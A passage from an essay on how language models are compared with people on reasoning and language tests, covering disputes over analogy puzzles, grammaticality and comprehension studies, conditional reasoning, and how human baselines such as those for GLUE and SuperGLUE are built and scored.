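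Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing its training data. They scrambled the alphabet and printed the new order above each puzzle. The new order included the sequences *b f z t n* and *p d i c s e*. If *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, then *p d i c* should become *p d i s*, since *s* now comes after *c*. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of the new puzzles. Hodel and West used the human results only to check that their puzzles were valid, not as a standard that GPT-3 had to reach.

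Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, carried out a larger version with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved between two and twenty letters, or replaced the alphabet with symbols. In a separate test, 301 people filled in the missing number in a three-by-three grid that followed some rule. These are the scores for people and GPT-4:

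| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter puzzles, average over all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Letter puzzles with one complication, such as reversed order | 36% | 27% |
| Number grid, last number missing | 72% | 81% |
| Number grid, missing number in a random position | 77% | 48% |
| Grid of symbols instead of numbers | 70% | 79% |

People solved the simplest letter puzzles about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did worse with unfamiliar ones. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked the robust grasp of analogy that people have.

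In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled puzzles also test counting, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models were known to count badly. To test this, they gave the puzzles to GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. They compared GPT-4 with 99 people on puzzles in which letters moved one place, and with another 97 on puzzles in which letters moved two places.

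GPT-4 alone did significantly worse than people. With code, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place gaps and 30 of 60 with two-place gaps, not significantly different from the human results. Nobody had told it to use code to find positions. It did about as well with a newly scrambled alphabet, so it was not relying on published answers. On one type of puzzle with two-place gaps, it got only one of ten right, and that was the only one where it used code to measure the gap.

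Lewis and Mitchell deny that a solver needs to know the letters' positions, because it is enough to see that *n* comes after *t* in the new order. GPT-4 could do that, since it always gave the right answer when they asked for the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to the counting explanation. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can glance back at the alphabet while they do it.

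Webb and colleagues were right to test their explanation that trouble with counting caused GPT-4's errors, but their experiment changed more than counting. GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning first, which could partly explain its improvement. The version with code also got another try whenever it declined to answer. The result still makes it doubtful that GPT-4 was incapable of the analogies, but it doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle.

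Counting also doesn't obviously explain the results on the number grids. When the missing number could be anywhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, although in a simple check it correctly located the gap nine times out of nine. This may well be because models learn to continue text, so they do best when the gap is at the end. That would help excuse the drop, but it would also mean that the 81 per cent was partly due to a convenient layout and deserves less credit.

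GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now obsolete, and reasoning models routinely write out their working. But the dispute will recur with any model that passes one version of a test and fails another.

### An inflated picture of people

Psychologists who study animals have argued about such excuses for more than a century. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour. This rule, Morgan's canon, was a caution against seeing too much of ourselves in animals. Curry argues in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief* that people often misread it as a ban on explaining behaviour by mental states, when Morgan asked only for the least mentalistic interpretation that is fair.

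The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against the opposite mistake. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of animals or the animal-like characteristics of people. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term for dismissing a model's ability because the model doesn't work in a recognisably human way.

Both cautions concern how we see the animal or the machine, but we can also be wrong about ourselves. In *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, Buckner gave the name "anthropofabulation" to the error of defining an ability by human standards and then exaggerating how well people meet them. In some studies, for example, children sat on the lap of someone they knew while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers who assume that human thinking doesn't depend on such support won't notice how much sitting with a familiar person might help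 the children.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds the same error in criticisms of neural networks, such as the complaint that they need far more examples than people do. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that a fair count might run to tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

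Critics also object that nobody can see how a network reaches its decisions, but people are not very transparent either. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose between options, and the experimenter then secretly hands them one they rejected. Most then explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. Like the Yale students who thought they understood zips, they have less insight into their own choices than they suppose.

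Buckner set language aside in that article, but the warning also applies to language. Critics who say that no human would overlook a contradiction, or accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds right, are holding the model to a standard that almost no one meets.

### "People make mistakes too"

Defenders of machine understanding often use this reply, and it works against anyone who treats a model's mistake as proof that it can't reason when people commonly make the same mistake. But the reply is not evidence that the model has the ability. Perhaps people and the model both lack it. For example, most people may not know how to test an abstract rule with four cards.

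Two people with the same error rate can still differ in competence. Suppose two pupils each get 90 out of 100 additions right. One has the whole skill but makes occasional slips, which she corrects when she checks her work. The other lacks part of the skill. This pupil can't carry from the tens to the hundreds and gets every sum that requires it wrong, even after checking.

Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 and 240 people a short story and asked which of two other stories was the better analogy, meaning the one whose events caused one another in the same way. GPT-4 was right 86 per cent of the time and people 78 per cent. People did equally well whether the right answer came first or second. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the right answer came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. With only 18 stories the exact figures don't mean much, but GPT-4 scored higher than people overall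 and was still influenced by the order of the answers, which was irrelevant and didn't affect people.

Researchers can also check whether two systems fail on the same questions. Suppose a person is right on a proportion *p* of the questions and a model on a proportion *q*. If their mistakes are unrelated, the proportion on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

$$e=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

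If the observed proportion is *o*, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, called Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

If people and the model are both right 80 per cent of the time, *e* is 0.68. When they agree on 96 per cent of the questions, kappa is 0.875, and they mostly get the same questions wrong. When they agree on 68 per cent, kappa is 0, and people's mistakes don't help us predict the model's.

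Unusual mistakes are not necessarily worse, and assuming they are would be mechanistic chauvinism. But they do affect what we can infer about other abilities. When a person makes ordinary human mistakes, we know from long experience what else they can do, whereas we need further tests to learn this about a system that makes different mistakes.

### When an excuse is legitimate

A determined defender can excuse any failure by saying that the prompt was confusing, the model had too little time, or some other process interfered. If no failure counts against the ability, the claim that the model has it becomes untestable. Bender and Koller's treatment of accurate translation risked the opposite problem, in which no success counts as evidence of the ability and the claim that the model lacks it becomes untestable.

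An excuse should therefore be something separate from the ability. Poor eyesight can excuse someone who misreads a sign, but it is no excuse to say that he understands the sign and just can't tell what it warns of, because telling what it warns of is part of understanding it. The letter puzzles are hard to judge because the two sides disagree about what counts as separate. Working out that *c* is the 24th letter of a scrambled alphabet is separate from reasoning by analogy, but applying "next in order" to an unfamiliar order is arguably part of it.

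A defender who blames a failure on an obstacle must also predict what will happen when someone removes that obstacle. If confusing instructions caused the failure, the system should pass when the instructions are clearer. The help must not supply the answer. Researchers can check this by giving the same help to a system that they know lacks the ability. If that system now passes too, the help explains the success. If the failure remains without the obstacle, as with Nim's signing, the defender should accept that it counts against the ability or propose another obstacle that someone can test. Each excuse that fails makes it more likely that the ability is missing.

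People and models should also get the same allowances, though not always the same test. If a model may write out its working, the people it is compared with should have pen and paper, and if people get practice, the model should too. If we say the woman was merely hasty about the two dates, we are predicting that she would find the conflict if asked to check the story again. We can ask the model to do the same. If both find it, neither mistake was good evidence of a missing ability. If only one finds it, the mistake counts against the other, provided the other had clear instructions and room to work.

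Having a good reason to blame a system's mistakes on performance rather than competence doesn't make the system reliable. A pilot who knows how to land but always panics is of little use to passengers, and someone who depends on a model's summary needs that summary to be right.

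## A case study: the same sentences, opposite verdicts on models and people

Researchers can agree that people and models should get the same allowances but disagree about what those allowances are, as two groups have since 2023. In tests by Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada, people did far better than language models. Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and several colleagues reexamined the same sentences and concluded that models did about as well as people, or better. The first tests used models from 2022 and 2023, which are long obsolete, so their scores matter here only because the two groups drew such different conclusions from them.

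### Eighty sentences, one at a time

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three models whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. The models were an early ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3. Ten sentences tested each of eight points of grammar, and half of the 80 broke a rule. They asked each model about each sentence ten times.

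The models were right between 56 and 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They answered "yes" to about three-quarters of the questions, so they did well on good sentences and badly on bad ones. They also kept changing their answers. Eighty people did the same task. They were not significantly better than the models on the good sentences, but they were far better at spotting the bad ones, and they improved as the sentences were repeated.

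Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned what English grammar rules out. People who think that models know grammar usually cite the fluent, correct sentences that models write. Dentella and colleagues reasonably argued that if those sentences are evidence for the ability, then mistakes that people wouldn't make should be evidence against it.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question tests both grammar and knowledge of what "grammatically correct" means. They gave each sentence a partner that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the two. On seven of the eight points, the grammatical sentence nearly always had the higher probability. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside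 clauses, which people had judged correctly only 47 per cent of the time. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more likely people were to have accepted it, with a correlation of about 0.7.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the original question, but told the models to answer C for correct and N for not correct, an instruction that only the people had seen before. Three of the four models they tried no longer leaned towards "yes". Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people, even by the original answer key.

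They also doubted the key, which counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43 per cent of people accepted sentences of this type. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's errors to tiredness, distraction and limited variation between speakers. But it seems odd to say that so many native speakers are wrong about their own language.

### Should models need a partner sentence?

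Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, complained that people and models now faced different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, whereas a model only had to assign the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, there should be a cut-off with most grammatical sentences above it and most ungrammatical ones below. The best cut-off they could find in the new data sorted only 60 per cent of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 per cent for davinci3, almost exactly the models' accuracy when asked directly.

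Leivada and colleagues added that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one, and that nobody had tested the pairs on people. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of C. The complaint is fair, but they don't show that such replies were common enough to change GPT-4's result. A more serious worry is that the original sentences were already online, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

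The cut-off argument sounds convincing, but it has a flaw, which Hu, Mahowald and others explained a year later in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* Suppose that a writer has a message *m* in mind and makes an error with a small probability ε, in one of *K* equally likely ways. The correct sentence *s* then has a probability of about *P*(*m*)(1 − ε), and a partner *s*′ containing one error has a probability of about *P*(*m*)ε(1 − ε)/*K*. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

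$$\log P(s)-\log P(s')\approx\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The message has dropped out, so only the error makes a difference. If the faulty sentence expresses some other message *m*′, the message comes back in:

$$\log P(s)-\log P(s')\approx\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{P(m)}{P(m')}$$

If ε is 0.01 and *K* is 100, for example, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as its faulty partner, but still less probable than a faulty sentence whose message comes up a million times as often. Something similar happened with GPT-2, which assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

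So even a model with a perfect command of grammar would have no clean cut-off, and the lack of one doesn't show that davinci2 and davinci3 lacked that command. The researchers predicted this overlap from their theory and found it in a test of 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

Leivada and colleagues also argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison differs from them. The mathematics doesn't address this argument, and davinci2 and davinci3 do differ from people in this way. Whether the difference matters depends on whether judging sentences is part of knowing a language. Lupyan (2025), one of Hu's co-authors, points out in *Large language models have learned to use language* that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make such judgements. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, don't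 seem able to make them either. The ability appears after further training on even a small set of instructions that includes no grammar judgements. We would expect this if the model already knew the grammar and only had to learn how to answer questions about it.

Both sides were therefore partly right. Davinci2 and davinci3 gave unreliable answers when asked whether a sentence was grammatical, but they had learned most of the grammar in question. According to Lappin, by 2026 models were approaching human levels in rating how acceptable sentences are and did better than people on subject-verb agreement.

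### Was Molly kissed?

The sceptics' next test used no grammatical terms. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions about who did what to whom, in language they described as deliberately simple, with common verbs and ordinary names. In one item, they wrote that "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asked whether, "in this context", anyone kissed Molly.

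The answer in the key is "no", because Molly gave the kiss. Most readers will probably have to look twice. With no comma after "Molly", the sentence starts as if Steve had hugged both women, and the reader has to reinterpret it at "was kissed", as in the sentence about the man who hunted the deer. Molly also goes from receiving a hug to giving a kiss, and the hug is irrelevant to the question. The words "in this context" also seem to make common sense relevant, and people who kiss someone often get a kiss back.

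Seven models and 400 people answered the questions. Each question appeared three times, and half of the trials included an instruction to answer in one word. The models as a group did not score significantly above chance, though the best of them, GPT-4, scored 83 per cent. People averaged about 90 per cent, and 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. Dentella and colleagues mention these 51 in case someone objects that the best model should represent models in general. By that standard, they say, the best people should represent people, and those people outscored GPT-4.

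They concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. Their best evidence is a single reply by Google's Gemini. In the text, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and the question was whether Franck was read to. Gemini wrote that it was impossible to be sure, partly because it had no information about what John was reading. No reasonable inference leads to that answer, and the question can be answered without knowing what John was reading.

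### Taking away the second look

Hu and Mahowald joined Adele Goldberg and Supantho Rakshit, both at Princeton, to run the items again. They reported the results in a preprint, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), and then in a longer published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They suspected people had done so well because they could look back at the sentences while answering, so they split 120 new volunteers into two groups. One group saw the statement and the question together, and the other saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

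People who could reread got 85.2 per cent right, and those who couldn't got 73.0 per cent. In the earlier study, Falcon had scored 76 per cent and GPT-4 81 per cent with one-word replies, so both models fell between the two groups of people. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, o1-mini from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, and both got everything right.

Rakshit and colleagues think the version without rereading is the better test of natural comprehension, because listeners can't replay a sentence and readers mostly go back when they have failed to understand something. This is a good argument if the question is how well people follow ordinary speech, although listeners in a real conversation could ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. But a model has the whole text available while it answers. If the question is whether models lack an ability that people have, people should have the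 text available too, and 85.2 per cent is the fairer figure.

It is still lower than the original 90. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to the earlier team counting two very easy check questions about the colour of a door, but the earlier team reported leaving them out. Even if the team had counted them, two perfect answers would raise 85.2 per cent to no more than about 87. Practice may account for some of the rest, because the original volunteers saw every question three times and the new ones only once.

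The rerun also raised doubts about the marking. In the original study, the researchers had marked each of the models' 840 replies, which could be any length, as right or wrong. Rakshit and colleagues showed these replies to 350 people and overturned a mark only if at least 80 per cent of the raters disagreed with it. This turned 191 wrong marks into right ones and 54 right marks into wrong ones, which raises the models' combined score by about 16 percentage points. Falcon had received no credit for one reply that exactly matched the answer key. But the raters clearly confirmed only about a third of the original marks, and for nearly two-fifths of the replies they didn't reach the 80 per cent threshold either way, so some of these replies may have no clear mark.

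Another analysis compared the log probabilities Llama 2 assigned to the right and wrong answers. The model had scored 66 per cent when asked, but it gave the right answer a higher probability on all 40 items. As in the grammar dispute, this shows that the model had the relevant information, but not that a user would have got the right answer from it.

### Who decides what is correct?

Sixteen of the 40 questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. In the original study and in both groups of the rerun, people made more mistakes on these than on the other questions, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. A reader who says that Molly was kissed may have understood that Molly kissed Donna and assumed that Donna kissed her back. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some people read the verb this way, but count the answer as wrong.

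Their paper also opens with a list of ten sentences, nearly all of which GPT-3 and ChatGPT misjudged, but gives no human results for comparison. One is a question about where to bury the "surviving dead" after a plane crash, and the models missed the absurdity. Most people in Barton and Sanford's experiment missed the same phrase. Dentella and colleagues say that people can process such sentences correctly on reflection, but extra time seldom helps people who fall for the Moses question.

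Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 volunteers to rate seven other sentences from the list on a scale from 1 to 7. The volunteers gave "The key to the drawers are on the table" an average of 4.71, although the verb should be "is". They gave "Dogs dogs dog dogs" 2.08, although linguists consider it grammatical (it means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs). By the researchers' count, the volunteers contradicted the official answer on six of the seven sentences. The researchers put the dividing line at 3.5, but the middle of the scale is 4, and using 4 lowers the count to five.

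GPT-4o's ratings depended on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, they correlated fairly well with ordinary people's. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it agreed with the official answers on five of the seven. So before anyone can say that a model has failed this kind of test, they have to decide whether it should answer like a linguist or like an ordinary person.

### The same 40 questions in Japanese

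The sceptics have since repeated their comprehension test on a larger scale. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), including Leivada, Günther and Masaya Yoshida, translated the 40 items into 11 more languages and gave them to 480 people and three newer models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. People did better in 34 of the 36 comparisons. In English, people's estimated accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 91 for Grok-3, 82 for GPT-4o and 75 for DeepSeek-V3.

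Bad marking is a less likely explanation for these results, because every reply had to be a single word. But the comparison is limited because the models couldn't write out any working, while the people had the text in front of them, and the researchers didn't test any reasoning models. They also replaced 39 volunteers who had failed a check, skipped questions or answered unusually fast or slowly, which probably raised the human average a little.

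GPT-4o scored 94 per cent in Spanish, about the same as people, but only 59 per cent in Japanese. Its Spanish score would be very hard to explain if it had no grasp of who does what to whom. The pattern looks more like that of a person who follows one language well and another badly.

### How each choice changes the verdict

The table shows how changing one choice at a time affects the verdict on the original 40 English questions. The figures for open replies from GPT-4 and Falcon are calculated from their one-word scores and overall averages.

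| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Which model from 2023–24? | Average of all seven: near chance, far behind people | GPT-4, 83%: well above chance, but behind people's 90% |
| Which people? | Average, 90%: ahead of GPT-4 | The 51 with perfect scores: further ahead of GPT-4, level with o1-mini |
| Can people reread? | Yes, 85.2%: ahead of Falcon and GPT-4 | No, 73.0%: behind both |
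| One-word or open replies? | One word: GPT-4 81%, Falcon 76% | Open: GPT-4 about 85%, Falcon about 56%, before the raters corrected any marks |
| Does "yes, she was kissed" count? | No: people and the weakest models lose marks | Yes: both would gain, but neither team reports how much |

Rakshit and colleagues call it nonsensical to combine the scores of different models, since the models differ in design and training. An average does give a rough estimate of how well a randomly chosen chatbot would have done at the time. But a claim that models in general lack understanding must also hold for the best ones, and we can't tell from an average whether any model could do the task.

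Most of the table no longer matters for newer models, because o1-mini and GPT-5 matched the strict key on every item, and no choice of volunteers or reading conditions can put people ahead of them. A sceptic could object that the reasoning models solved the items like logic puzzles, though the same objection arguably applies to the people who went back over the sentences.

### When the inference is the right answer

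Leivada and Günther then worked on a test with nearly the opposite demands. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) studied how 25 models and 313 people interpret sentences with "if" in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The models, tested in late 2025, included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn. He hasn't mowed it. Is it true, based on what Mary says, that he got the money? In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" only rules out *p* being true and *q* false:

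$$p\rightarrow q\;\equiv\;\neg p\lor q$$

When *p* is false, *q* can be true or false, so Paul might have earned €50 for cooking dinner. But most people take Mary to mean that he gets the money only if he mows, so they answer "no".

In another item, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry, but the pizza is there whether or not he wants it, so the expected answer is "yes". Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, after a well-known example about biscuits on a sideboard.

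| | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| "If" always means "only if" | No | No |
| Answer that counts as right | No | Yes |
| People who gave it | About 88% | 57% |

People and models did about equally well on control questions, where the context settled the answer, but models did much worse on the critical ones. Morosi and colleagues found that twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept closely to the logical meaning of "if". Eight others treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the right answer to the lawn question but not to the pizza question. Llama 3.3, one of these eight, scored 97 per cent on questions like the lawn one and 17 per cent on questions like the pizza one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the logical group, scored 11 and 3 per cent. Reasoning models did no better overall than the rest.

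Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning accurately but often miss what a speaker implies, which they attribute to a tendency to ignore context. The results support this for the models they tested, though people missed the pizza inference in more than two out of five cases. A respondent who never draws it differs from the average person but answers a given question as many people do.

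### How far the two answer keys conflict

The 2024 test also required inference, so it is an overstatement to say that it penalized inference while the 2026 test required it, leaving models no way to win. None of the statements in the 2024 test contains a negation, yet "no" is the right answer to half of the questions. To conclude that nobody kissed Molly, the reader has to assume that the text would have included the kiss if it had happened. The answer "No, Paul didn't get the money" also goes beyond what Mary literally said, because it assumes that she named the only condition that counts.

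So under both answer keys, readers are expected to infer more than the text states, and they can lose marks if they refuse. One reply in the 2024 study said that the text didn't settle whether Molly had hugged John and got no mark, although the marking rules were supposed to accept replies without a clear error. Moskvina and colleagues count every "unclear" as wrong. Someone who answered by strict logic alone would do badly on half of the original questions and on all of Morosi's critical ones.

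The keys conflict only when a reader infers that something happened that the text doesn't mention, such as a return kiss. That inference counts as an error under the 2024 key, while a conclusion that also goes beyond the literal meaning earns credit under the 2026 key. This affects at most 16 of the 40 original questions, and probably fewer, because the inference makes no difference when the right answer is already "yes".

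One can reasonably defend treating these cases differently. Mary has a purpose in speaking, and her listener can use it to work out what she meant: if she intended to pay Paul whatever he did, she would have had no reason to mention the lawn. The other test gives the reader no such purpose to reason from. The sentence reporting that Molly kissed Donna isn't meant to hint at a second kiss, so a reader who infers one is guessing about what else happened. The 2024 test was also meant to show whether readers can keep track of who did what, which would be harder to see if the answer key allowed guesses.

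This justifies the two keys, but not everything the researchers concluded from them. Someone who assumes a return kiss may have kept track of everyone correctly, so that answer is poor evidence of insensitivity to meaning. The wording of the questions was also a problem. "In this context" encourages readers to use common sense in the test that penalises it, and "based on what Mary says" encourages them to stick to her words in the test that requires them to infer more.

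The twelve logical models may therefore have understood Mary's hint but taken the question to be about her exact words. One could easily test this by asking them what an ordinary listener would conclude. Morosi and colleagues gave no instructions beyond the question itself, and GPT-4o's shifting grammar ratings suggest that such an instruction could matter a great deal. But people got the same question, and nearly nine times out of ten they took Mary's offer the way she presumably meant it.

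## Which people set the bar: average, expert or best

To claim that a model has reached human level, researchers need a human score to compare it with, called a human baseline. In the dispute over the 40 comprehension questions, GPT-4 was further behind the best volunteers than behind the average one. The choice of comparison group matters in a similar way whenever a model's score lies within the range of human scores. Producing a baseline means recruiting people, paying them, explaining the task and combining their answers, and any of these steps can change the result by more than the gap between people and the model.

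### How researchers make a human baseline

In 2019, researchers often compared language models on GLUE, a set of nine English tests. One involves judging whether a sentence is acceptable, another whether two questions mean the same thing, and several whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people did on these tests. The "Muppets" were BERT and BigBird, two of the best models of the time.

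Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. The workers first practised on 20 examples of a test, for about $7.60 an hour, and had to get 65 per cent right to move on to the main task, which paid about $17 an hour. For nearly every test, the researchers picked 500 questions at random, had five people answer each one, and took the majority's answer as the human answer. People averaged 87.1 across the nine tests, compared with 83.9 for the BigBird model and 80.5 for BERT.

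The researchers rightly called this a conservative estimate. Linguistics PhD students had previously scored 71.3 on the acceptability test, where 0 is no better than guessing, while the crowdworkers scored 66.4. BigBird scored 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers and about six below the students.

Practice also affected the scores. On the test about pairs of questions, BERT got 89 per cent right and people got 80. But BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, whereas the workers had seen 20, along with short instructions that didn't quite match the official answers. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its score fell to 78 per cent. In the nested-sentence test that Lampinen reexamined, the models did not have the advantage over people.

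SuperGLUE, a harder successor with ten tests, raised the human standard. According to *SuperGLUE* (2019), workers earned an average of $23.75 an hour and qualified only if they did at least as well as the median worker during practice. Five of them then voted on each answer. The human score therefore reflects the combined judgment of people from the better half of the pool, and an ordinary person working alone might not reach it.

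Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, pointed out that only six of SuperGLUE's ten human scores came from this procedure, while the other four came from earlier papers with different methods. The table shows four of the ten tests, with the best score on each among the five leading models in 2023.

| What the test asks | Who answered | How their answers were combined | People | Best model |
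|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | Non-experts, 300 of 1,400 questions | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Which answers does a passage support? | Four native speakers, the whole test | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers, 500 of 3,000 questions | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
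| Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | Crowdworkers from the better half, 100 questions | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |

Models beat people on six of the ten tests, but Declerck and colleagues doubted that this meant much. The models usually took the whole test, while people took only a sample of it. With 100 questions, chance alone could easily move a score of 89 by six points either way, so the model's 3.4-point lead on the yes/no questions is weak evidence that it was better.

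They also suspected that low pay had lowered people's scores, since one of the tests paid only $3.60 an hour. That may be true, but they didn't test it, and Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment with the Moses questions suggests that money helps only a little.

Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. One question asks what affects changes in an object's motion. The key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Understanding the question would not lead a person to agree with both marks, but a model trained on thousands of similar examples can pick up some of the key's quirks. Part of a superhuman score may therefore come from reproducing mistakes made by the people who wrote the key. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not establish that either models or people were better.

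New tests still need human baselines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Declerck and colleagues also want researchers to publish each person's answers. That seems the most useful request, because readers could then work out the average, the best score or the result of a vote themselves.

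Some comparisons between models and people don't measure human performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets it at 100 per cent on a set of office tasks and on household chores because people routinely do them. That figure is probably too high, since people make mistakes even on routine tasks such as answering questions. When researchers ask how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests the building of financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate because the rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague checked their work. Its pass mark reflects what the job requires, which is sensible for someone who needs a spreadsheet but doesn't show whether a model is as good as a person.

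### One score, several verdicts

Suppose people average 80 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their scores are roughly normally distributed. A model scores 88 per cent, which is 0.8 standard deviations above the average. If Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point, the model beats

$$\Phi\left(\frac{88-80}{10}\right)=\Phi(0.8)\approx 0.79$$

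or about 79 per cent of people. To reach the 95th percentile, it would need 80 + 1.645 × 10, or about 96 per cent.

Now let five people vote on each question. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k}\approx 0.94$$

So the model loses to a committee of people most of whom it would beat individually.

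| Human baseline | Score | The model, at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 80% | Ahead |
| Average of the better half | 88% | Level |
| Majority vote of five, with unrelated mistakes | 94% | Behind |
| 95th percentile | 96% | Behind |
| Best of 20 people, on average | 99% | Behind |

The score for the better half is correct only if practice identifies those people perfectly. A short practice round can't, so SuperGLUE's selection probably raised its baseline by less than that score implies. The best score also depends on how many people take the test, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

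The figure for the vote is also fragile. Suppose half of the questions are easy and people get 95 per cent of them right, while the other half are hard and people get 65 per cent right. The average is still 80 per cent, but a vote of five now scores only 88 per cent, level with the model. Voting can even lower the score, because it corrects random slips but reinforces mistakes that most people share. If people had a 36 per cent chance of getting each question right, which was their average on Beucler and colleagues' faulty questions after reflection, a vote of five would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

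In *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, Philosophy Bear complained about the human score of 100 per cent on SuperGLUE's pronoun test, which uses sentences like the one about the sports car and the mail truck. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, scored about 96. According to Declerck and colleagues, the human score came from a vote among the selected crowdworkers, whereas Philosophy Bear recalled that the benchmark's makers had simply assumed an attentive person would get everything right. On related tests, individual crowdworkers averaged 92 per cent, and Nangia and Bowman's less selected voters scored 96. The tests were not identical, but on these figures PaLM was ahead of the average individual, roughly level with Nangia and Bowman's voters and behind the selected crowdworkers' vote.

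Whether a model beats the average person can also depend on the age of the people tested, at least with pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with people in five age groups. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 87.1 per cent, clearly above the averages for people over 40 but not clearly different from the average of 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 per cent, above every group's average.

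An individual is a fairer comparison than a committee for the claim that models use language at least as well as ordinary people, because we credit individuals with understanding. A committee's vote is better for checking whether a test has clear answers. An expert's score is useful when a model is going to do an expert's job.

### Average at everything

A bar at the median sounds modest, but it becomes demanding when it applies to many abilities at once. Suppose there are ten, and that how well a person does on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of being at or above the median on all ten is

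$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

so only one person in 1,024 manages it.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions generally do well on others, although researchers dispute the reason. Someone above the median in reasoning is therefore more likely to be above it in memory too, so more people are above the median in every ability than if the abilities were independent.

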